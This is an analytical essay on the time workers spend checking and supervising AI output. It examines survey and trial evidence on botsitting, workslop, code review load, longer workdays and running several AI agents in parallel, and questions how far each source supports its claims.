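The figure that Dellinger credited to an "AI Work Institute" comes from *The Work AI Index*, a Glean survey. Its lead author, Rebecca Hinds, heads Glean's Work AI Institute. The survey covered 6,000 people who did most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and a quarter each in the United Kingdom and Australia. It ran from December 2025 to January 2026, so respondents were describing the tools available that winter.

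Of these workers, 87% used AI and 75% said it made them more productive. They estimated automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what Hinds and colleagues call "botsitting", which is close to checking time as defined here. They spent 2.3 of those hours supplying context, such as explaining which version of a file was final, 2.2 supervising output, 1.7 debugging, and 0.2 cleaning up and switching between tools.

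Subtracting 6.4 from 11 leaves a net saving of 4.6 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* suggests this subtraction by comparing the two averages and concluding that more than half of the saved time "comes back in another form". The result is right only if both averages cover the same people and respondents had not already subtracted any checking time from the 11 hours. In *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, Newport reports that Hinds said in an interview that workers do not count *all* of the time they spend waiting for AI agents. If respondents had already subtracted some of their checking time, the net saving is more than 4.6 hours.

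The saving could also be smaller. Respondents spent 27% of their time with AI, or about 4.7 hours a week, learning the tools and building agents. If they left that time out of the 11 hours too, the saving almost disappears, although some of the learning should be useful later.

The net saving also varies between countries. In the United Kingdom edition of Glean's *The Work AI Index 2026* (2026), workers reported saving 12 hours and spending 6.3 on botsitting, for a net saving of 5.7 hours. In the Australian edition, they reported saving 10 hours and spending 6.5 on botsitting, for a net saving of 3.5 hours. Almost all of the difference comes from the hours workers reported saving, because botsitting took nearly the same time in both countries.

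Only 13% of all respondents said that AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance. Hinds and colleagues attribute much of the gap between this figure and the 75% to hidden labour. But the two questions set different standards, because a person can be slightly more productive at a company whose performance has not improved *significantly*. Most employees also know far more about their own work than about their employer's results. The gap is a reason to doubt that individual gains add up to much for companies, but it does not measure the hours spent checking AI output.

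Glean has a commercial interest in the largest item in the breakdown, supplying context, because it sells software that connects AI to a company's documents and data. In its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean blames lack of context for "eating the gains". The survey is not fully independent of the Berkeley study, because Aruna Ranganathan is an author of both, but it uses different data, and most of its authors work at universities.

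Some checking is part of doing the job well. Respondents who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. The first group was also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month. An employer that tried to eliminate botsitting would probably get worse work.

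### Feeling faster and being faster

Workers estimated the 11 hours themselves, and people can misjudge whether AI saves them time at all. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR attributed the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the tool's suggestions.

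Checking may feel like part of using the tool rather than separate work. A developer may remember that the code appeared in seconds but forget the half hour spent getting it to work. If office workers make the same mistake, the 11-hour figure is too high. Their estimate of 6.4 hours of checking could also be too high or too low.

The trial is weak evidence of how large the error is for anyone else. It included only sixteen developers, and experts working on familiar code have less to gain from AI than most people do. They also used tools from early 2025, which were far less capable than today's coding agents.

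METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but it does not settle whether such developers are still slower with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR warned of selection effects and described its results for newly recruited developers as "very weak evidence". Selection is hard to avoid in a trial like this because participants must do some tasks without AI, which gives the developers who gain most from AI the most reason not to take part.

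### Work that lands on colleagues

Part of the checking falls on people who did not produce the work. For example, Ranganathan and Ye saw engineers finishing colleagues' half-complete code. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen a rise in low-quality submissions made with AI, which take up their core developers' time. An outside contributor may generate such a submission in minutes, but a maintainer has to read it before rejecting it.

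Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp used the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, Fortune (2025) reported. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

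Employees said they spent almost two hours dealing with each piece of workslop. Using the employees' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per employee, and at over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month.

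Hinds and colleagues found much shorter incidents. In their survey, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, but each clean-up took about 20 minutes on average. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked. Workslop is bad by definition, and people recalling a case will tend to think of a memorable one, while a clean-up can be as small as correcting a date.

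The Glean breakdown also suggests that most workers spend far more time on their own AI output than on anyone else's. Clean-up and switching between tools together took only about 12 minutes a week. However, some workers may have counted reviewing a colleague's AI draft as supervision, and an engineer who spends every afternoon repairing other people's code would barely change an average over thousands of office workers.

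Neither survey compares its results with the time before AI, when people also sent each other poor work. Recipients of workslop had to guess that AI had produced it, and they may have blamed AI for some bad writing that people had done themselves. In the Glean survey, though, 41% admitted that they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked.

### Reviewing twice as much code

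*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact picture of what happens to reviewers, using company records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly number of completed pull requests within a year.

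The average developer's monthly output doubled. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. Because the number of code reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
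| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read code closely and have nothing to say, but with so many more approvals, they probably read some of them quickly. He and colleagues counted reviews rather than hours, so a doubled load does not mean that reviewers spent twice as long on them.

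Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than the same developer's other work, after adjusting for size and month. Reviewers commented on them slightly more but did not ask for more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a queue building up because the number of reviewers was fixed. The company shortened the overall delay mostly by letting more code skip human review, and pull requests that received written comments were still slower in 2026 than before the target.

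Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. But reverts still created more work because the total number of pull requests grew. For a typical developer, the estimated number of reverts rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

Bug fixes grew even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number, while new features grew to 2.1 times theirs. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code. If many were repairs to new code, the company was counting part of its checking time as extra output. Reverts are also a crude measure of faults, because a fault can go unnoticed for months or make later changes harder without anyone undoing the change that introduced it.

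This company was unusually well placed to gain from AI because it had no spending limits on tools and plenty of new code. In parts of the codebase created since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% when they adopted AI. In older parts it rose by 12%, too little to distinguish from no change. The result for older code fits METR's finding that AI did not help experts on mature projects.

### From code to finished software

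If reviewing and other human work delay the release of software, AI should increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

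Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (small saved changes to a project), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users). Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. They estimate it at 0.25, fairly close to zero.

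A simplified version with a single stage shows what 0.25 means. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it afterwards, with equal weights and both starting at 1. Finished output is then (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If AI doubles A while H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises output by no more than 26%, because the same people still have to deal with the code.

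The figures fit this model, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long code review took. Developers may have packed more changes into each release, or used AI for experiments they never meant to publish. Demand could also be a limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally increased, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch did not. Some of the extra code might therefore have been of little use even if it was reviewed quickly.

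The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the extra code got through review, but only after the company had handed much of the reviewing to AI.

### Do better models need less checking?

A better model should make fewer mistakes, so each piece of work should need less checking. But people may give it more to do. If each document takes half as long to check but someone produces three times as many, total checking time rises by 50%.

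Nobody appears to have measured checking time across several generations of models. Hinds and colleagues plan to follow workers over time but have published only one survey so far. In it, 74% of people who used AI for at least half of their working time were frequent botsitters, compared with 35% of light users. This fits the idea that more use brings more checking, though heavy users may also have harder tasks.

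Demirer and colleagues come closest to a comparison over time. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With the later agents added, the increases were 180% and 30%. The newer tools helped developers release more software, but a smaller share of the coding gain reached users, which suggests the stages after coding became more of a bottleneck.

The records that He and colleagues analysed are more encouraging in one respect, because the share of reverted changes did not rise even as human review became rarer and thinner. Either the code needed less human attention than before, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. Both would save checking time. He and colleagues also found no extra gain for AI users compared with non-users after any of three major model releases, but this result is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the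 last release.

People may also check less than they should because a tool is usually right. Pilots and control-room operators grew less watchful as automation became more reliable, and the Glean survey may show something similar. In it, 92% of Claude users admitted to passing on work they had not properly checked or understood, or to a similar lapse, compared with 34% of Microsoft Copilot users. Copilot users also reported productivity gains less often. The people who choose Claude may differ from those whose employer gives them Copilot, so the comparison does not show that better tools make people careless. Still, a fall in checking time would not in itself be good news, because people might be checking less than they should.

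Agents change the kind of checking as well as the amount. In research cited in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, people who worked with an autonomous agent said they understood its work less well than the work of simpler AI tools. They have to reconstruct what the agent did before they can judge it. In a June 2026 survey by BCG, nearly half of respondents said they now spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. That time includes more than checking. Even so, 42% of frontline respondents who used AI regularly reported saving at least a full working day a week.

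Checking will probably shrink least in jobs where one mistake can do serious harm. In the Glean survey, 32% of healthcare workers sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they had not fully checked, compared with 39% of all respondents. A nurse who uses AI to summarise a patient's medication still has to compare the summary with the record, even if the last hundred summaries were correct.

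## Fewer breaks and longer working days

A worker can start an AI tool by typing one line, though checking its output can take hours. At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, people could type a prompt during almost any pause. Many sent prompts over lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some sent a "quick last prompt" as they left their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Ye told Counts that people also sent prompts in the evening when they had an idea.

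Starting a task used to take more effort, which incidentally protected breaks. A designer who had an idea at lunch had to return to her desk, open the right files and face a blank page, so she usually waited. Now she can type a sentence into an AI tool and keep eating. When the answer arrives, she will probably read it, and she may send a correction if it is slightly wrong.

Prompting felt more like chatting than like a formal task, so people rarely thought of it as extra work. Some realized only in hindsight, once they were prompting through most of their breaks, that the breaks had become less restful. A questionnaire might have missed this change, because someone who prompts on and off through lunch could honestly report taking an hour's break.

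### What a short break does

According to the effort-recovery model, a common explanation of why breaks help, work uses up attention and energy, and people regain them once they stop facing similar demands. By this logic, a designer who reads a chatbot's reply over lunch doesn't recover, because she is still doing the morning's work.

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 22 samples totalling 2,335 people to estimate the effects of breaks of ten minutes or less. It measured these effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

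| Outcome | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More energy | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Better performance | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |

The effects of short breaks on energy and fatigue are small but fairly well supported. A random person from the break group would feel more energetic than a random person from the comparison group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect. The effect on performance is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, both overall and for mentally demanding tasks, where the estimate was slightly negative (−0.09). Employers who want people to take short breaks can therefore make a stronger case based on well-being than on output.

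Longer breaks improved performance more, with each extra minute adding about 0.07 to the effect size. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining tasks. If so, prompting through lunch is probably worse than prompting while a file loads. However, they also cite a study in which a 40-second pause improved attention.

Albulescu and colleagues did not test the Berkeley pattern directly. Nearly all the breaks they studied were free of work, so they could not compare them with breaks in which people kept working. They cite an earlier study that linked work-related activities during breaks to lower well-being, worse sleep and worse mood. But people may work through their breaks because they are already overloaded, which would produce the same link. Only two of the experiments followed people up, so the averages describe how people feel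 just after a break and are weak evidence of what happens after months without proper breaks.

Evening work is a separate problem. *Psychological detachment*, the subject of much of Sabine Sonnentag's research, means mentally leaving work behind during time off. Some of the Berkeley workers told Ye they felt less able to disconnect, which suggests they had lost some of this detachment. Experiments with ten-minute breaks can't measure how much it harms someone to write a prompt at nine in the evening.

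### The ActivTrak analysis

The most widely reported measurement of longer days comes from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), published on 29 October. It uses records of computer activity at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September 2026, according to Tech Times UK. ActivTrak grouped the 9,140 workers by daily AI use. Light users spent less than 10 minutes a day, regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users spent more than 45 minutes across at least five sessions. The workday span averaged 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes.

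*Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, calls these figures the "active workday" and reports that AI users put in up to 90 minutes more work. But the figures are spans of time that include lunch and school runs.

Wilkins also attributed the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users, which does not fit ActivTrak's other figures. Heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, and the share of the day outside scheduled hours was almost the same for both groups, at 32.3% and 31.9%. If these are shares of the span, the 18 extra minutes imply a span of about 8.4 hours for heavy users. A span of 9.1 hours would have meant about half an hour extra. So the people with the longest days were probably light or regular users.

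The after-hours figures are also strange, because they would mean that non-users spent almost two and a half hours of a 7.6-hour day working outside their scheduled hours. The schedules in the software probably don't match the hours many people keep, so some of the work counted as after-hours may have been done during their normal working day.

ActivTrak has published quite different results at other times. In March 2025, it reported that AI users' workdays were only 8 minutes longer (ActivTrak, 2025). *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* (Williams, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found AI users had 9% more days of "healthy utilisation" (its term for a sustainable amount of productive time) than non-users.

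Four months later the company argued that deep use of AI shortens the workday. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) reported on 120,620 users at 1,009 organisations. Those who had built AI most deeply into their work had an average workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes less than the group one level below. Altemus, who manages ActivTrak's Productivity Lab, concluded that these people were "working smarter". However, the article gives no span for non-users, so readers cannot tell whether the deepest users had shorter days than people without AI.

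The July spans also look too short. AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time in a span of 6 hours 46 minutes, which leaves only 12 minutes for lunch and anything else. ActivTrak may have calculated the span differently in July and October, so comparing the two sets of hours would be unwise.

ActivTrak's *Glossary* describes a monitoring product that lets employers compare the workday spans of their own AI users and non-users. Employers might buy it because they fear overwork or hope for shorter days, so ActivTrak has no clear commercial interest in either result. It does have a reason to publicise large differences.

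### The same hours in a longer day

A span can grow by 90 minutes without any extra work. Suppose a designer normally works from nine to five with an hour for lunch. After she starts using AI, she sends a prompt over breakfast and two more at lunch, leaves four minutes early, and looks at one last result in the evening. (The times are invented.)

| Part of the day | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
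| Breakfast | No work | 8:30, one prompt (1 minute) |
| Morning | 9:00–12:00 | 9:00–12:00 |
| Lunch hour | No work | Two prompts (2 minutes) |
| Afternoon | 13:00–17:00 | 13:00–16:56 |
| Evening | No work | 17:59, checks a result (1 minute) |
| **Working hours** | **7 hours** | **7 hours** |
| **Workday span** | **8 hours** | **9 hours 30 minutes** |

Monitoring software would probably record slightly more than seven hours on the second day. In an example on ActivTrak's support pages, a 15-minute break counts as two minutes of active time, three passive and ten inactive, because the software by default waits five minutes before treating someone as away. It could therefore record a one-minute prompt as several minutes, but far fewer than 90.

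Even so, the designer no longer gets an unbroken lunch, and she has work to think about from half past eight until six. The span of her working day may be a better measure of how long work stays on her mind than of how much work she does.

A day with a longer span can also be easier. Someone who goes to the gym at three and makes up the time in the evening has a longer span but works no more than before. *Personal Productivity and Well-being* (2021), a chapter of a Microsoft report on changes in work during the pandemic, raised this problem before generative AI was common. People's spans grew when they started working from home, partly because they mixed work with the rest of their lives, so their working time may have grown less.

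### Do busier people adopt AI more?

Even if AI users do work longer hours, AI may not be the cause. For example, a company might have equal numbers of managers, who work nine hours a day, and assistants, who work seven and a half. If 80% of the managers and 20% of the assistants use AI, and it changes nobody's hours, the average user works 8.7 hours and the average non-user 7.8. This 54-minute gap is larger than the lower end of ActivTrak's range.

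Something like this probably happens in practice. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that the time workers said AI saved them rose steeply with education, income and seniority. This finding is about time saved rather than AI use, but people have to use AI to save time with it. Senior staff also often work long days regardless of AI.

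ActivTrak's categories may widen the gap further. Heavy users are those who spend more than 45 minutes a day with AI tools, which is easier in a nine-hour day than in a five-hour one. If the sample included part-time staff, they would have been more likely to be classed as light users or non-users.

The light users give the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused most of the difference. If every group of AI users had an average span of at least 8.4 hours, as the published range suggests, even people who used AI for less than ten minutes a day averaged spans at least 48 minutes longer than non-users did. To cause a difference that large, ten minutes of prompting would have to lengthen the span, as it did on the designer's day, for a large share of light users on most days.

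Workdays in general have not become longer as AI has spread. TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the average workday became 2% shorter across all the employees ActivTrak tracked, based on data from January 2023 to December 2025. If AI had added an hour to the workdays of half the employees, the average would have risen by 30 minutes unless something else had offset it. This is weaker evidence about the AI agents of 2026, because the data end before most people had them.

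A better test follows the same people over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between them, such as those between managers and assistants. ActivTrak's earlier *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) did this in a before-and-after comparison of 10,584 users at 376 companies.

### Evenings, weekends and extra rest

He and colleagues also followed the same people over time at the software company that had ordered its engineers to double their output. After adopting AI, developers were active on about one more day a month, and the time between their first and last recorded events of the day grew by about 40 minutes. That span had averaged only 4.7 hours because the records included only commits, reviews and new pull requests. He and colleagues warn that these measures overstate any increase in hours, since each extra piece of output adds a timestamp.

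A rough calculation suggests that this could account for most of the 40 minutes. If a developer leaves *n* timestamps at random moments in an eight-hour day, the expected time between the first and last is 8 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) hours. Four timestamps give 4.8 hours, close to the developers' average before AI. Five give 5.3 hours, which is 32 minutes more, although the working day is still eight hours. Pull requests per active day rose by about a quarter when developers adopted AI, the same proportion as going from four timestamps to five. Real timestamps are not random, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

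The increase in activity at unusual hours is harder to explain by higher output alone. He and colleagues counted an event as off-hours if it happened more than five hours from the developer's typical time of day in 2024. The share of such events rose from 7% to 11%. Producing more at the same times of day would not have changed the share, so some activity probably moved into the early morning or evening. Part of it may have come from AI agents that people left running, and part from the pressure to double output.

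Weekend activity rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month, or roughly one extra weekend day every three months. A day counts if it has at least one commit, so the extra day could involve anything from a minute of work to a full day.

ActivTrak's March 2026 report contains more dramatic weekend figures, with productive hours up 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays. These figures cover all employees, whether or not they used AI, so they cannot show that AI caused the increases. Most office workers do little work at weekends, so even a 58% rise may amount to only a few minutes per person. In the October analysis, heavy AI users and non-users had nearly identical after-hours shares, which suggests little change.

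Some surveys suggest that AI gives people more rest. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers by the video-calling company Zoom and the pollster Morning Consult. Among those who used AI, 76% said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day, and most used the time to step away from their desks, for example to exercise or run errands. Zoom sells AI features, so it has an interest in this result. But both this result and ActivTrak's could be true, because someone who runs an errand during the day and finishes work later has more time away from their desk and a longer span between starting and finishing work.

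*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives a more modest estimate, also from a survey. The share of work time that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about six minutes in an eight-hour day. The paper describes this as a fall in work intensity that ordinary productivity statistics would miss. The estimate would be too high, though, if respondents who wrote prompts during a coffee break counted the whole break as leisure, as the Berkeley workers might have done.

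## Running several AI tasks at once

At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, people often kept several tasks going at once instead of resting while AI worked. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version. Others ran several AI agents in parallel, each doing a multi-step task with little help, or returned to long-shelved tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background. They felt they had a "partner" helping them through their workload, but they also kept switching their attention and had a growing number of tasks open.

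For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who were experienced at running AI coding sessions side by side. The participants ran sessions in parallel mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for the AI. They spent about 45% of their coding time with several sessions open and 49% with one. When they ran several, three was the most common number. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

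An agent may finish, hit an error or stop to ask a question while its user is concentrating on something else. All 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed said that coordinating and monitoring sessions took extra effort. One could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it. The interviewees most often missed errors and questions, so they sometimes returned to a session and found it had been stuck for a while. Because the researchers looked for people who already worked this way, the interviews can't show how common the practice is.

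*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said their tasks took less mental effort. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this and a lighter workload. Keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest activities, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding. So workload can fall while work becomes more intense, if agents do the typing and people have to follow and judge code they did not write.

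Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a moderate correlation of 0.34). But someone who already dislikes their job may find any monitoring tiresome. Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

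### What switching costs

Sophie Leroy, who studies attention at the University of Washington Bothell, uses the term *attention residue* for thoughts about one task that linger after a person moves on to the next. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments on it, in one of which people did a word task and then appraised CVs. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people who finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than those who didn't finish it and those who finished without time pressure. They were also the most confident that they had fully completed the word task. Leroy proposes that finishing under time pressure gives people a sense of closure, which frees their attention for the next task.

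A developer who starts an agent and turns to something else leaves a task unfinished each time, so Leroy's results suggest that running agents in parallel should produce a lot of residue. However, the agent keeps working on the task, whereas nobody continued the word task while Leroy's participants read CVs. Handing a task to an agent might make it easier to forget, as handing it to a trusted colleague would, or harder if the developer expects mistakes.

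Writing notes before switching tasks may help. Lawyerist, a website about running a law practice, reports that in later experiments by Leroy and Theresa Glomb, people had less attention residue if they wrote down where they were and what they planned to do next before switching. Half of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed already kept written logs of their sessions, partly to help them resume work later.

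Interruptions can also change how people do the task being interrupted. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager answering emails. Each person answered three batches of 12, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. The questions were about human resources in one batch and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

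| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the emails | 22.8 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| Number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and made no more errors. That excludes the time they spent answering the supervisor, so they did not necessarily finish sooner. They also wrote slightly shorter emails, which probably explains part of the difference. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this took more effort and caused more stress. An employer who measured only output would not have seen the added effort and stress.

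Related questions were about as disruptive as unrelated ones. If the same is true of agents, a developer would gain little by keeping all of them on one project.

The evidence on interruptions is mixed, though. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper from Sacred Heart University, found the reverse, with interruptions lengthening the task but not affecting stress. The effect may therefore depend on the task and on whether people respond by speeding up. Mark and colleagues' participants also worked for only about 20 minutes per batch, and the researchers could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions or become increasingly stressed. It helps that users can make agents wait, unlike a supervisor who phones.

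### The "AI brain fry" survey

In March 2026, researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, named the mental fatigue of supervising AI "brain fry", and the term spread quickly. Their *Harvard Business Review* article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), drew on a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes.

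The share reporting AI "brain fry" was about a quarter in marketing and 5% in legal and compliance work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds*. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* relays a senior engineering manager's account of using several tools to weigh technical decisions, draft text and summarise information. The manager's effort had shifted from solving the problem to managing the tools.

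Because the question asked about *ever* having had such fatigue, one bad afternoon would count. *KI skal være til hjelp, men kan gjøre oss stresset og utbrent* (Eriksen, 2026) describes a Chinese study of 480 people who used AI at work every day. About half felt exhausted by constantly having to check the AI's facts or rephrase their requests. They were probably heavier users than the American sample, but much of the gap may come from the different wording of the questions. Neither figure shows how many people are tired because of AI on a typical working day.

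In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue. Workers with brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue and 39% higher on major errors than those without it. The error figures compare self-reported scores, not counts of mistakes. Of the workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

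People rated themselves as more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more productive with three, but their ratings fell beyond three. Rogelberg wrote that productivity "plummeted" at four or more tools, while Search Engine Journal wrote that it "dipped".

This is a count of tools, so it does not set a limit on how many agents one person can supervise. A developer with four Claude Code sessions open is using one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, a search assistant and a slide generator on the same presentation is using three. People who use four or more tools may also be those who have not yet found one that works well for them.

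Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. Bedard and colleagues explain this by distinguishing emotional exhaustion, which burnout measures focus on, from short-term strain on attention and working memory. Getting rid of dull work can reduce the exhaustion without reducing the strain.

The survey collected answers only once, so it cannot show that supervising AI caused people's fatigue. Tired people may find monitoring harder, and people in overloaded jobs may have both more AI to supervise and other reasons to be tired. The brain fry question also relied on workers to judge the cause of their own fatigue, which is difficult after a day that included meetings and deadlines as well as AI. BCG wrote in its summary of the "Brain Fry" article that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, but Rogelberg wrote in his headline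 that brain fry is making workers more exhausted.

BCG sells advice on adopting AI and might benefit from the remedy proposed for AI exhaustion, although the finding that AI can exhaust people does not obviously promote its services. Julie Bedard, a BCG partner, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign roles and train people rather than give up AI, and consultancies are paid to help with both. This commercial interest does not make the survey wrong, and Wu and colleagues, who are university researchers, also found that many people consider supervision demanding.

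### One person and four agents

Suppose a developer is writing a design document while four agents work on code. Each agent runs for 27 minutes and then stops with a question or a result. She spends three minutes dealing with it and sets it going again. The stops are evenly spread, she notices each one immediately, and afterwards she needs one minute to find her place in the document. (All these times are invented.)

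Each of her four agents stops twice an hour, so she is interrupted eight times. Each time, she spends three minutes on the agent and one minute finding her place in the document again. That leaves 28 minutes an hour for the document, in stretches of three and a half minutes. With seven agents, she would have only four minutes an hour for it.

| Arrangement | Interruptions per hour | Time left for the document | Length of each stretch |
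|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, 27-minute runs | 8 | 28 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| The same four agents, handled together | 2 | 34 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Four agents, 57-minute runs | 4 | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Eight agents, 57-minute runs | 8 | 28 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

In return, the four agents in the first row do 216 minutes of work every hour. If most of that work is useful, her employer will gladly accept that the document takes longer, and she may too. But design work needs sustained thought, and she might never get far with it working three and a half minutes at a time.

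The second row shows that much of the problem comes from unpredictable timing. If every run took exactly 27 minutes, she could start the agents three minutes apart and deal with all four in a 12-minute round every half hour. No agent would wait, and she would have the other 18 minutes free. Real agents stop at irregular times, so she must either accept interruptions or leave some agents idle. Idle agents bother people too. One of the Microsoft developers called missing a stalled session "wasting my agent's time".

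Better displays can help with this. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who each worked with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less context switching. They did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The tasks were short and the researchers were testing their own tool. The pattern is still plausible, because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped without making its code easier to judge.

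### Do longer runs mean fewer interruptions?

If agents can work longer without help, each one should interrupt the developer less often. In the example, lengthening the runs from 27 to 57 minutes halves the interruptions. The benefit disappears if the developer then doubles the number of agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence that people do step in less. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But at those averages, someone who went from one session to two over the same period would have gone from 5.4 interventions to 6.6.

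Among users in general, the median run, from a prompt to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds, which is hardly long enough to start anything else. Only the longest runs grew much. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The developer's 27-minute runs would have been rare last winter, but they are probably more common with today's agents.

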